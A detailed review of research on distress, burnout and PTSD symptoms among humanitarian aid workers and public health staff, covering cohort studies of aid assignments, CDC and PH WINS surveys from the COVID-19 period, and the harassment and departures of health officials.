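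Jachens and colleagues measured secondary traumatic stress, the PTSD-like symptoms that can follow indirect exposure, alongside PTSD and burnout. The average score for secondary traumatic stress was 35, only three points below the cut-off. But these scores overlapped heavily with the other measures, with a correlation of 0.68 with PTSD symptoms and 0.64 with exhaustion. Exhaustion and detachment, which are supposed to be two parts of burnout, had a correlation of only 0.56. This overlap makes it hard to distinguish workers distressed by other people's trauma from those who are exhausted.

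Ordinary work stress is linked to exhaustion even after accounting for trauma symptoms. The odds of high exhaustion were about 12.6 times as high for women whose effort most exceeded their rewards as for women with the best balance. When Jachens and colleagues adjusted for PTSD and secondary traumatic stress, this ratio fell to 6.1 for women, and from 18.3 to 9.9 for men. They did not report whether secondary traumatic stress still predicts exhaustion among people with the same balance of effort and reward.

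More recently, Mahato, Paw and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the link between mental health disorders and professional quality of life*, scored burnout and secondary traumatic stress separately in aid workers on the border between Thailand and Myanmar. Workers with more stress, depression and PTSD scored higher on both, so scoring them separately did not show that they have different causes. The scales also measure symptoms, whereas the theory of vicarious trauma is mainly about changed beliefs. A better test would be to ask staff who interview survivors and budget staff in the same safe office whether they still think other people can be trusted, and compare their answers.

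### Attacks and aid cuts

Conditions have worsened since most of these studies. According to Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026), attackers killed 350 aid workers in 2025, wounded 322 and kidnapped 235, nearly twice the number kidnapped the year before. State authorities detained or arrested another 280. Gaza accounted for 186 of the deaths, more than two-thirds of them from aerial bombardment. A United Nations statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026) reports 82 deaths in 2026 by mid-August.

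Almost all the victims are national staff, the group researchers have studied least. The International Rescue Committee (2026) reports that 349 of the 350 people killed were national staff. Save the Children (2026) counted about 3,496 national staff and 134 international staff among the victims of attacks over five years.

Governments have also cut aid funding. More than 280,000 aid workers lost their jobs after the United States reduced its foreign aid in 2025, and most of them live in poor or war-torn places with little other work (Gelineau, *What to know from the AP's report*, 2026). In a survey of people who had worked for the American government's aid agency, nearly half of the former foreign service officers who responded said their household had lost two jobs because of the layoffs (described in Newhouse, *Survey shows the toll of USAID's closure on former employees*, 2026). In a United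 Nations survey of 855 women-led groups in 52 countries, organisations reported rising demand, collapsing budgets and unpaid staff (summarised in Down To Earth, *Aid cuts leave one million women and girls without crisis support*, 2026).

The cuts can also make the work more dangerous. In Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2025* (2025), agencies said they were cutting security posts and communications. In Eco-Business' *Aid worker deaths hit record high, but 2025 could be worse* (2025), the report's lead author, Abby Stoddard, said the cuts would probably lead to more deaths. Deaths fell slightly in 2025 from the previous year's record, but injuries and kidnappings rose.

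These counts of attacks and lost jobs do not measure anyone's mental health. But the remaining staff have more work and less job security, the same imbalance that was associated with exhaustion in Jachens and colleagues' survey. If that link is causal, exhaustion will have risen even in offices that nobody has attacked.

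## Studies that followed aid workers before and after assignments

Martinmäki's team questioned MSF staff before departure, soon after they returned, and again about two months later. In the two weeks before they left, 30 per cent scored above the depression cut-off, compared with 32 per cent on their return, so the figure on return does not by itself show that the work had harmed them.

A survey given only after aid workers return can't separate harm caused by the assignment from strain they already had when they left. Employers need to know the difference because better managers and shorter assignments might reduce the harm from an assignment, while someone who is exhausted before leaving may need a longer rest at home. Two cohort studies assessed international aid workers both before and after assignments, and their results differ on depression and anxiety.

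### Nineteen aid organisations

Lopes Cardozo, Crawford and colleagues (2012), in *Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers*, describe what they believe was the first study to follow aid workers before and after assignments. They approached 88 organisations, found that 40 met their criteria and persuaded 19 to take part. From December 2005, a contact person at each agency gave questionnaires to staff who were about to spend three to twelve months abroad. The agencies reported handing out 414 questionnaires, and 212 people from 17 agencies returned usable answers. The respondents were 34 years old on average, 59 per cent were women, and 70 per cent had been on at least one earlier assignment.

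The researchers used the Hopkins checklist for anxiety and depression and the Maslach inventory for burnout.

| | Before leaving | On return | 3–6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 212 | 169 | 154 |
| Anxiety above cut-off | 12 (5.7%) | 20 (11.8%) | No lasting increase |
| Depression above cut-off | 22 (10.4%) | 33 (19.5%) | 31 (20.1%) |
| High exhaustion | Starting level | Higher | Still higher |
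| High detachment | Starting level | Higher | No lasting increase |

The paper gives the first anxiety rate as 3.8 per cent, but 12 out of 212 is 5.7 per cent. The lowest anxiety rate in Cameron and colleagues' review is also 3.8 per cent, so the review may repeat the error. The rate of anxiety doubled during the assignment if the count is right, and tripled if the percentage is right.

The share of aid workers scoring above the cut-off for depression nearly doubled and had not come down by the last questionnaire. MSF's interviews showed that the cut-off overstates how many people are ill, but it was the same each time, so the rise is still meaningful. The average depression score rose from 1.33 to 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 4. This is a real but not drastic change, roughly equivalent to everyone answering one step higher on three of the 15 questions.

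Only five people met the cut-offs on all three burnout scales before leaving on assignment, and that number did not change significantly. Of the three scales, only exhaustion rose and stayed above its starting level.

### Predictors in the first cohort

About a fifth of the group, 41 people, had a history of mental illness. Their odds of anxiety were 4.2 times those of the others, though with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 12.5. The 4.2 is a single estimate for all three dates, and people with a history were already more anxious before they left. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues found no sign that the gap widened in the field, so the estimate doesn't show that deployment is especially dangerous for people with a history of mental illness. They recommend that agencies ask candidates about past mental illness in order to offer support, which seems reasonable,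 but the result is a poor argument for turning anyone away.

Each extra point on the social support scale went with 11 per cent lower odds of depression, but this too was a single estimate across all three dates, so it does not show that support protected people during the assignment. More motivated workers had slightly lower odds of feeling that they accomplished little (7 per cent lower per point), but cause could run either way, since people who feel useless tend to lose motivation.

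In this study, "extraordinary stress" meant events from earlier in life, such as a serious car crash, a life-threatening illness or a mugging. People had 47 per cent higher odds of detachment for each additional point on the scale of these events.

The most informative result concerned chronic stressors on assignment, such as poor housing, heavy workload, lack of recognition, bad communication and worries about security. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 11 per cent higher odds of depression on return, relative to before departure, so a worker who scored ten points higher would have about 2.8 times the odds. The link also grew stronger between departure and return, as one would expect if the stressors caused the depression. Exhaustion was linked to chronic stressors just as strongly, but the researchers give one estimate for all three dates, which can't show whether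 that link changed over time.

The cohort was too small to show whether traumatic events on assignment do much damage. Workers who had experienced five or more had about four times the odds of high exhaustion of those who had experienced none, but the plausible range for that ratio was 1.3 to 13, and trauma exposure as a whole did not significantly predict exhaustion. For depression on return, the plausible range included both a large increase and a large decrease.

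Staff who had a higher opinion of their organisation had slightly higher odds of anxiety, the reverse of what most people would guess. The researchers suggest that people who admire their employer blame themselves when things go wrong. That may be right, but the researchers tested many predictors against several outcomes, and a few such links will turn up by chance.

### The Médecins Sans Frontières cohort

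The MSF study was almost three times as large. Between December 2017 and February 2019, researchers from outside MSF approached staff at briefings in its Amsterdam office, and 609 took part. They came from 76 countries and went to 27, with a fifth of the participants going to Syria or Iraq. The average assignment lasted a little over six months. 502 people completed the questionnaires on their return, and 373 at follow-up.

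On average, little changed. The mean depression score was 1.59 before departure, 1.57 on return and 1.59 at follow-up. The share above the cut-off for anxiety fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Exhaustion rose slightly, from 1.66 to 1.81 on a scale from 0 to 6, and was still 1.78 two months later. Energy changed most, dropping from 71.5 to 62.8 out of 100 and then recovering to 68.3.

Depression nearly doubled in one cohort and held steady in the other, and anxiety moved in opposite directions. Martinmäki suggests the results may differ because people already hurt by earlier assignments were more likely to join the 2012 study, or because MSF trains and supports its staff better than the average agency.

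The timing of the first questionnaire probably also matters. MSF staff filled it in between leaving home and flying out, whereas participants in the earlier study completed theirs days or weeks before departure. Someone who has just said goodbye to their family and sat through a security briefing on Syria is likely to be nervous, so some of the later fall in anxiety may be relief at being back. If nerves also raised the first depression scores, they could have hidden some harm from the assignment. A questionnaire several months before departure would give a better baseline.

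### Sorting people into trajectories

A group's average can also stay nearly the same when most people improve a little and a few get much worse. Growth mixture modelling is a statistical method for finding subgroups that change differently over time.

Each person has up to three scores, which form a line over time. The analyst assumes that people belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical starting point and direction. A computer estimates each group's typical line and the probability that each person belongs to each group. The analyst does this for one group, two groups and so on, and compares how well each version fits the data, with a penalty for adding groups.

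Martinmäki's team tried dividing the sample into up to five groups on each of five measures. Five groups gave the best fit statistics, but several of those solutions included groups with 1 per cent of the sample or less, and the team settled on three or four groups that it could interpret. The group names are the team's, slightly simplified here.

| Measure | Healthy throughout | Worsening | Unwell throughout | Improving |
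|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 82% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Emotional exhaustion | 77% | 6% | 17% | – |
| Anxiety | 76% | 11% | – | 14% |
| Depression | 73% | 15% | 12% | – |
| Work engagement | 86% | 4% | 9% (less engaged) | – |

On each of the five measures, between 73 and 86 per cent of the aid workers were in the healthy group. The share who were healthy on all five can't be higher than 73 per cent and is probably lower, because someone could have few symptoms of PTSD and still be getting more depressed.

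The groups that got worse were small, but their scores changed a lot. In the worsening group for PTSD, the average score rose from 8 to 25 and then 29, just under the usual cut-off of 31 to 33. In the one for exhaustion, the average rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on return and had fallen only to 3.0 two months later. The improving group for PTSD went from an average of 27 before departure to 4 at follow-up. Many of them may have been dreading the assignment, which would make their early scores closer to pre-traumatic stress than to the after-effects of an old trauma. Some improvement is also likely in any group selected for unusually high scores, because people who are measured during a bad week tend to score closer to their usual level later.

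Strain from before the assignment shows most clearly in exhaustion. Nearly three times as many people were exhausted throughout as became exhausted in the field. Most of the cohort had worked on earlier assignments, so some of this strain may have come from their previous posting. Martinmäki raises this possibility and recommends long enough rests between assignments. However, the number of earlier assignments did not predict which group people fell into, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

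The groups are less clear-cut than they look in a table. People whom the model placed in the worsening group for depression had on average a 76 per cent probability of belonging there, so a fair number may be misclassified. The team also reports that depression and work engagement kept deteriorating after people came home. But it fitted straight lines through the three dates for those two measures, so any group that got worse during the assignment had to keep getting worse at the same rate afterwards in the model. The raw figures give some support for a small continued rise in depression, with 32 per cent of people above the cut-off on return and 34 per cent at follow-up.

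### Who stayed well

Before departure, the MSF staff also answered questions about three things that might protect them. The first was sense of coherence, the sociologist Aaron Antonovsky's term for how understandable, manageable and meaningful a person finds life. The second was coping self-efficacy, which here meant confidence in one's ability to cope with traumatic events. The third was perceived support from family, friends and partners.

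Sense of coherence was the most consistent predictor. On every measure the team looked at, each extra point on the scale, which runs from 13 to 91, was associated with 4 to 7 per cent lower odds of being in the worsening group. A ten-point difference would correspond to odds between a third and a half lower. The association with being unwell throughout was stronger, with odds 9 to 17 per cent lower per point.

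People with more coping self-efficacy were less likely to start out with high scores, but it did not predict who got worse on any of the five measures. An agency that used it to choose staff would mostly be measuring how candidates felt at the time. People with more social support were less likely to have high levels of depression, exhaustion or PTSD symptoms throughout the study, but support predicted worsening only for depression, where the result was barely statistically significant.

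Among the MSF staff, women had about three times men's odds of worsening anxiety and nearly four times their odds of worsening depression. Sex made no significant difference in the first cohort. Sexual harassment may account for part of the gap among the MSF staff, as 18 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men reported being harassed during the assignment. Harassed women showed larger increases in depression and anxiety, while harassed men showed larger increases in PTSD symptoms.

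Each extra month away was associated with 16 per cent higher odds of worsening depression. Burnout on return was less common after longer assignments, possibly because people who were burning out went home early. About 12 per cent of those who returned had cut their assignment short. People on longer assignments were also more likely to have raised PTSD scores throughout, but this is hard to attribute to the length of the assignment because they had the symptoms before it started.

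None of these predictors is necessarily a cause. A person who is already a little low may well say that life makes less sense than it used to, so a poor sense of coherence could be an early symptom of depression. The group whose depression worsened started slightly higher than the healthy group, at 1.6 compared with 1.4. The team did not ask about past psychiatric illness or events outside work, such as divorce or a death in the family, and either could both lower a person's sense of coherence and worsen their health. The team also tested 66 combinations of predictor and group without adjusting for the number of tests, so about three would look significant by chance. Chance can't explain the results for sense of coherence, which held for every group, but it could explain one-off findings such as the link between support and worsening depression.

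In another analysis of the same cohort, however, a higher sense of coherence before departure sometimes predicted *worse* health on return. Martinmäki considers whether people read the questions differently after months in a crisis zone, where being treated fairly may mean something else, but she checked the questionnaire and found it stable enough to compare over time. She leaves the contradiction unexplained. The safest reading is that sense of coherence helps identify people who may need more attention, and that nobody yet knows whether raising it would keep them well.

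### The people who are missing

Some people dropped out of both cohorts, and those who did worst may have been least inclined to fill in another questionnaire. Of the original 212 people in the 2012 study, 22 were above the cut-off for depression before they left, and 33 of those who replied were above it on return. Even if everyone who didn't reply was below the cut-off, the number would still have risen by half. If they were all above it, the rate on return would have been 36 per cent.

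The MSF result is more vulnerable to missing data. The rate of depression on return would be 26 per cent if everyone without a score was well and 46 per cent if they were all depressed. It was 30 per cent beforehand, so the data are compatible with either a modest fall or a serious rise. Martinmäki's team checked for bias and found that people who dropped out had started with much the same health as those who stayed, and that filling in the missing scores statistically did not change the results. These checks are useful, but they rely on the answers people did give, so they cannot distinguish someone who left in good health, broke down in the field and never replied from someone who lost interest. Other absences probably made the group look less healthy than it was, since 46 people missed the follow-up because they were already on a new assignment, and they may have been among the fittest.

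The selection of healthy staff before the first questionnaire is harder to correct for, and people badly harmed by an earlier assignment are unlikely to volunteer for another. In the MSF cohort, 78 per cent had been on an assignment before, as had 70 per cent in the 2012 study. Both studies therefore mostly describe people who had returned to the work, and they provide less evidence about the effects of a first assignment. A study by Greene-Cramer and colleagues (2021), which Martinmäki summarises, found that aid workers with one previous deployment were three times as likely to fall outside the resilient groups as those with none or several. Its sample was small, and Lopes Cardozo was one of its authors, so it may not be independent of the 2012 cohort.

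Neither study followed a comparison group that stayed at home. In half a year, some people's depression would have worsened wherever they were, for example because a relationship ended or a parent fell ill. Following colleagues at headquarters over the same months would have helped to show how much of the worsening was unrelated to the assignments.

### Everyday stressors and dramatic events

Several findings held in both cohorts despite their differences. Most people stayed below the cut-offs. Exhaustion rose during assignments and remained higher months later, though the average rise at MSF was small. People who felt well supported tended to be in better health. Ordinary job stressors were a more reliable guide to who was struggling than the number of traumatic events.

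MSF staff rated 39 possible sources of stress in the field. The most common sources of high stress were the climate, unclear communication within the project, workload, travel and the security situation, each rated highly stressful by roughly one person in six. Martinmäki then compared how much of the variation in people's scores on return each kind of stressor explained on its own. General harassment here means non-sexual mistreatment by others on the assignment, such as constant scrutiny or questioning of someone's competence.

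| Stressor | Distress, women | Distress, men | Exhaustion, women | Exhaustion, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic events | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Field stressors | 5.7% | 7.5% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| General harassment | 7.8% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| Sexual harassment | 3.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against traumatic events, because staff rated how stressful they found each field stressor, while the researchers only counted traumatic events. A person's rating of their own stress is bound to track their distress more closely than a count does. The list of field stressors also included some traumatic experiences, and the chronic stressors in the 2012 study included threatening checkpoints, so the "everyday" stressors included some real danger. Exhaustion may also have affected how people remembered their workload.

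Two further results suggest that the pattern is not just an artefact. General harassment accounted for more than traumatic events did, even though the questions on harassment were about how often it happened, not how stressful it was. When the MSF team adjusted for each person's health before departure, field stressors still predicted worse health on return, but traumatic events did not. The second result is stronger because it rules out the possibility that people who were already unwell complained more about their jobs.

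Traumatic events can still do harm. Few people in either study went through many of them in a single assignment, and those who did may have needed a lot of help. The two kinds of stress can also make each other worse. Among the women in the MSF cohort, the link between traumatic events and distress was stronger for those who had also been sexually harassed.

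## Workforce surveys and departure records from public health during COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare everyday job stress with more dramatic experiences in much larger samples, drawn from health department staff. Most of these staff went home at night, unlike an aid worker in South Sudan, but many worked very long weeks, and some received threats from the people they were trying to protect.

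### The CDC surveys of 2021 and 2022

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed staff of state, tribal, local and territorial health departments in March and April 2021. Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation*, report that 52.8 per cent of the 26,174 respondents had symptoms of at least one mental health condition in the previous two weeks. (The first version gave 53.0 per cent, before the team corrected the depression figures.) Symptoms of PTSD were the most common, at 36.8 per cent, followed by depression at 30.8 and anxiety at 30.3. About 8 per cent had thought they would be better off dead or had thought of hurting themselves.

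These figures are again the shares of respondents who reached a screening cut-off. The PTSD questionnaire has only six questions, each scored from 0 to 4, and an average of 1.75 counts as a positive screen. The true rate of illness is therefore probably a good deal lower, as it was when psychologists interviewed the MSF staff.

Four national associations emailed the survey link to about 24,000 members and asked supervisors to pass it on to everyone in their organisations. Roughly one in ten public health workers answered, based on a 2014 estimate of the workforce. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and Bryant-Genevier and colleagues call their respondents a convenience sample. They also compare these respondents with the general population, where about 41 per cent had symptoms, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from June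 2020, nine months earlier.

The differences within the sample are more useful than the overall rate.

| Working conditions | Depression | Anxiety | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 hours a week | 23.5% | 24.4% | 27.3% |
| 41 to 60 hours | 33.3% | 32.3% | 40.4% |
| More than 60 hours | 45.6% | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| Able to take time off | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| Unable to take time off | 44.1% | 42.4% | 51.5% |

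People who work 60 hours a week probably find it hard to take leave, so the upper and lower parts of the table partly describe the same people. Bryant-Genevier and colleagues did not adjust for this overlap. Someone who is already depressed may also feel less able to take time off.

Of the 8,586 people who could not take time off, 64 per cent worried about falling behind, 61 per cent had nobody to cover for them and 59 per cent felt guilty. Only 18 per cent had an employer who refused. That is about 1,560 people, or 7 per cent of everyone who answered the question, although the paper's discussion section mistakenly gives the figure as "nearly 20%" of the whole workforce. A rule guaranteeing leave would therefore have helped few of them, and most needed a colleague to cover their work.

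Seventy-two per cent of respondents had felt overwhelmed by their workload or by balancing work and family. Of these, 45 per cent scored above the PTSD cut-off, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Far fewer respondents, 11.8 per cent, had received job-related threats, but 62 per cent of them scored above the cut-off, compared with 33 per cent of those who had not been threatened. The share above the cut-off was almost the same among respondents who had caught COVID-19 and those who had not.

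Threatened staff had the highest rate of probable PTSD, but overwhelmed staff were about six times as numerous. If each link were wholly causal, feeling overwhelmed would account for about 5,100 of the probable PTSD cases in the sample and threats for fewer than 800. The first number is surely too high, because feeling overwhelmed, unlike being threatened by someone, is close to being a symptom itself. Even so, threats would have to be far more harmful than they appear here to match the effect of workload across a whole department.

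*Workplace Violence and the Mental Health of Public Health Workers During COVID-19* (2022), a follow-up analysis of the same survey, tried to isolate the effect of hostility. It counts threats, bullying, harassment and stigma as violence, and nearly one in three workers had experienced at least one of these, according to a CDC summary. Before adjustment, staff who had felt bullied, threatened or harassed were about twice as likely as others to score above the PTSD cut-off. After adjustment for other differences, including whether people had caught COVID-19 or lost a relative to it, any form of hostility was associated with a 31 per cent higher likelihood of PTSD symptoms. The increase was 21 per cent for depression and anxiety, and 26 per cent for suicidal thoughts.

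Much of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect other differences between the groups, since people who were abused also tended to work longer hours and deal more with the public. The rest is unlikely to be chance, because symptoms became more likely with each additional kind of hostility. However, distressed people may notice or remember more hostility, and a single survey cannot rule this out.

The CDC repeated the survey in March 2022 and received 26,069 responses. Koné, Horter and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation*, report that the share with at least one condition had fallen to 48 per cent and the share with PTSD to 28.4 per cent. Suicidal thoughts had not changed significantly. The share able to take leave had risen to 75 per cent, from 61 per cent of those who answered the question in 2021. If leave protects people as well as the table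 above suggests, this change would account for about three and a half points of the fall in PTSD, which was more than eight points in total. Some of the rest may reflect differences between the samples, since the two surveys did not follow the same people. The most distressed staff may also have left between the surveys, although the 2022 survey was open to anyone who had worked in a health department during 2021.

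### A representative sample and a Canadian one

The Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey, or PH WINS, has a better sample. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, and an association of state health officials run it every few years, using staff lists from the agencies. Between September 2021 and January 2022 they sent it to nearly 138,000 state and local employees, and 44,732 completed it, a response rate of 32.5 per cent. The foundation's description of PH WINS as nationally representative is fair for the employees invited, but two-thirds of them did not respond.

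The main finding from PH WINS was that 56 per cent of respondents had at least one symptom of PTSD. This is not directly comparable with the CDC's 53 per cent, which counts anyone who scored above a cut-off for any of several conditions. The nearest equivalent to the CDC's PTSD figure is the 25 per cent of PH WINS respondents who reported three or four symptoms, which the foundation treats as probable PTSD.

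Belita and colleagues (2024) surveyed 671 Canadian public health workers between November 2022 and January 2023, recruiting them through the emails and social media of professional organisations. More than three-quarters worked in Ontario.

| | CDC, spring 2021 | CDC, March 2022 | PH WINS, 2021–22 | Canada, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 26,174 | 26,069 | 44,732 | 671 |
| Sample | Convenience | Convenience | Representative, 32.5% response | Convenience |
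| Probable PTSD | 36.8% | 28.4% | 25% | – |
| Depression | 30.8% | 27.7% | – | 26% |
| Anxiety | 30.3% | 27.9% | – | 22% |
| Felt bullied, threatened or harassed | 23.4% | – | 16% | 54% |
| Received threats | 11.8% | – | – | 35% |
| Considering leaving | – | 27.8%, including some who had left | 32% | 33% |

The surveys found fairly similar rates of symptoms. In each survey that measured depression, between a quarter and a third of staff scored above the cut-off, and the PTSD rate in the representative sample was close to the rate in the CDC survey nearest in time. This is some evidence that the CDC's convenience samples were not wildly unrepresentative.

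The surveys agree much less on harassment. PH WINS asked only about harassment by people outside the health department, which may explain part of its lower figure. The Canadian respondents could look back on nearly three years of the pandemic, compared with one year for the CDC's respondents in 2021. Belita and colleagues also excluded anyone who had joined after the pandemic began. People with something to report were probably also more likely to accept an online invitation to a survey about stress, and with only 671 respondents, a small number of them could raise the rate.

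The Canadian burnout figure of 64 per cent needs the same caution as the Kakuma figure. Belita and colleagues used a questionnaire with separate scales for exhaustion and disengagement, each running from 1 to 4, and counted as burned out anyone who averaged at least 2.25 on the first and 2.1 on the second. Both thresholds are below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so someone whose answers leaned slightly towards denying the symptoms could still count as burned out. Belita and colleagues also cite another Canadian survey from the same months that put burnout at 79 per cent among 2,055 workers.

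Leaders attracted more hostility than their staff. In PH WINS, 41 per cent of executives had felt bullied, threatened or harassed by outsiders, compared with 16 per cent of the whole workforce, and 59 per cent felt that outsiders had undermined or challenged their expertise. Workload was a more widely shared problem. Ninety-one per cent of the Canadians had felt overwhelmed, and 73 per cent felt underpaid. Those who felt underpaid had 3.4 times the odds of depressive symptoms, while those who felt bullied, threatened or harassed had 1.85 times the odds. As with Jachens and colleagues' aid workers, poor reward for high effort seems to be at least as good a marker of distress as more dramatic experiences such as harassment.

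### Scientists who spoke in public

Many of the scientists who explained the pandemic on television worked at universities, so these surveys did not cover them. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed scientists in several countries who had talked to the media about COVID-19, and 321 replied. *Death threats, trolling common for scientists who speak to media about COVID* (Thompson, 2021) reports that 15 per cent had received death threats, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 42 per cent had felt emotional or psychological distress. Six people said they had been physically attacked, according to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021).

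Van Noorden (2021), *Nature*'s features editor, acknowledges in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* that the respondents selected themselves. The invitations came from the magazine and from science media centres in five places, which put journalists in touch with experts. He gives no response rate, so the 15 per cent could apply to most outspoken scientists or only to the angriest.

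The following year the journal *Science* surveyed a broader group of 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, including those who had never spoken to a reporter. According to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* (2022), 510 replied, or 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of them reported at least one type of attack. That is about 194 people, or 2 per cent of everyone *Science* contacted, and the survey provides little information about the other 9,075. Eighteen respondents, or 3.5 per cent, had received death threats, according to a news report quoted in Nagel's *Almost 2 in 5 Covid-19 researchers have faced harassment, survey finds* (2022). Two had moved to a safe house.

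Publicity probably explains much of the gap between 15 and 3.5 per cent. In the *Science* survey, researchers who got more attention in the news, on social media or as policy advisers were harassed more, as were those who publicly took certain positions, such as opposing the use of ivermectin as a treatment when it lacked good evidence. Climate scientists who often appear in the media also report more abuse. However, recruitment can exaggerate the link. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment* describes a 2022 survey of American doctors and scientists recruited through Twitter. Two-thirds of the 359 respondents had experienced harassment on social media (Becker's Physician Leadership), but people who avoid Twitter were unlikely to have taken part.

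Most of *Nature*'s respondents remained willing to deal with journalists despite abuse, and 85 per cent said their dealings with the media were always or mostly positive. But those who got the most abuse were the most likely to say that it had greatly affected their willingness to speak again. A health ministry looking for experts in the next epidemic may find that some of the best-known ones no longer respond.

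### What employers did

In *Nature*'s survey, more than two in five of the scientists who had received abuse never told their employer. Nearly 80 per cent of those who did got support, so a little under half of all the abused scientists received some. One woman who had received a death threat got a parking space closer to her office, and her university's IT department blocked some of the people who regularly sent her abusive emails.

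*Science*'s survey found much less support from employers. Of the harassed researchers, 8 per cent had received technological help from their employer, 7 per cent legal help, 6 per cent mental health support and 5 per cent security support, so at most 26 per cent had received any of the four. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since some help, such as a better parking space, might not fit any of these categories. The scientists in *Nature*'s survey were also probably more prominent, and a university may do more for scientists whose television appearances its press office arranged. In either case, an employer that waits for complaints will miss many of the people who need help.

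Health departments mostly relied on employee assistance programmes, which typically offer a few confidential counselling sessions. In the CDC's 2021 survey, 66 per cent of staff had access to one, but only 12 per cent of those had used it. Of all respondents, 27 per cent did not know whether their employer had one, and one in five had needed counselling in the previous month and not received it.

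A year later, three-quarters of respondents said their employer had not increased its support for mental health. Those who had noticed an increase found signs of appreciation most useful (63 per cent), followed by working from home (58 per cent) and flexible schedules (55 per cent). They had fewer symptoms than other staff, but that may be because better departments do many things well, or because depressed people judge their managers more harshly.

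Police protection may help threatened staff more than counselling does. Jeff Duchin, the health officer for the Seattle area during the pandemic, said that he had good support from the county sheriff and that threats against him had since fallen sharply (CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*). He also said that abuse of frontline workers had caused a wave of early retirements. Departure records are the obvious way to check this.

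### Intending to leave and leaving

About a third of the staff in both PH WINS and the Canadian survey were considering leaving within a year. The Canadian figure excludes people who were unsure, and is 29 per cent when calculated as a share of all 671 respondents. Harassment was associated with a greater wish to leave in both surveys. *The Role of Harassment in the Mental Well-being* (McCall, Alford and colleagues, 2022) found this association among local staff in PH WINS, and harassed respondents in the Canadian survey had 1.64 times the odds of intending to leave.

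*Voluntary Separations and Workforce Planning* (Leider, Sellers and colleagues, 2021) tracked how many people who answered PH WINS in 2014 actually left their agencies. The agencies had supplied staff lists in 2014 and 2017, so anyone whose email address appeared only on the first had presumably gone. Of the 15,128 people studied, 33 per cent left.

By late 2017, 49 per cent of those who had said they were considering leaving or planning to retire had left, compared with 25 per cent of those who had said neither. Stated intention is therefore a useful warning for a manager, since people who expressed it were about twice as likely to leave. It is still a poor forecast, because about half of them were still there three years later.

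These rates also imply that about a third of the staff had said they might leave, but that this group accounted for only about half of the departures. A department that tries to retain only the staff who say they might leave will therefore miss about half of those who go.

A link between harassment and intention to leave is therefore weak evidence of how many people harassment drives out. In an invented example, harassment raises the share of a workforce thinking of leaving from 30 to 40 per cent. If those extra ten in every hundred behave like the people in the 2014 survey, total departures over three years rise from about 32 to about 35 per cent. That increase of about three percentage points is a real loss, but much smaller than the ten-point rise in stated intention.

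Dissatisfaction also predicted stated intentions to leave more strongly than actual departures. Dissatisfied employees had 2.8 times the odds of saying they might leave, but only 1.3 times the odds of leaving after Leider and colleagues adjusted for stated intentions. The second ratio understates the effect of dissatisfaction, which influences departures partly by changing intentions. Age, short service and a temporary contract predicted departure more strongly than dissatisfaction did, though some temporary staff may have left because their contracts ended.

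### The "exodus" of 2017 to 2021

Leider's team repeated the comparison across the first part of the pandemic and published it in *Health Affairs* in 2023. *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees* (McDill, 2023) reports that 46 per cent of staff left their agencies between 2017 and 2021. The figure was 74 per cent for people aged 35 or under and 77 per cent for those with five years' service or less.

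Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, one of the universities involved, published its announcement under the misleading title *U.S. governmental public health workforce shrank by half in five years* (2023). Agencies hire replacements, so a department can lose half its people in four years and end up the same size. Some of those who leave also move to another health department.

It is also unclear how much of the turnover the pandemic caused. Losing 46 per cent of staff over four years is about 14 per cent a year. The earlier study found a loss of 33 per cent over three years, or about 12.5 per cent a year. Its figure for everyone on the staff lists, including people who had never answered the survey, was 37 per cent, or just over 14 per cent a year. So the annual rate either rose slightly or did not rise at all, depending on which earlier figure is the better comparison. Some rise could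 still be hidden, because the people most inclined to leave go first, so the yearly rate for any fixed group should fall over time. The paper's title calls the departures an "exodus", which suggests a break with the past that these rates don't show, though the rest of the title states that the departures started before COVID-19.

According to Harvard's summary, the *Health Affairs* team speculated that criticism, harassment and threats probably drove many of the departures. They may be right, but a missing email address cannot confirm it, because an address also disappears when someone retires on the planned date, accepts a better-paid hospital job, loses a temporary post or dies. Leider and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier study that they do not know why people left. They also had to consider whether some of the people counted as leavers had only married and changed their names.

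### Officials who left and officials who stayed

News reports and board minutes contain more information than staff lists about why people left, at least for senior people. Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, started from a journalists' list of departures and searched for all public information about each case. They found 222 state and local health officials who left their posts between March 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 were dismissed and 24 left in other ways.

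Reports of harassment accompanied 80 of the 222 departures, or 36 per cent. The share of officials who left because of harassment could be higher or lower. Some harassed officials may have retired for other reasons, such as a sick parent, and some with no reported harassment may have received threats that they never mentioned to a journalist.

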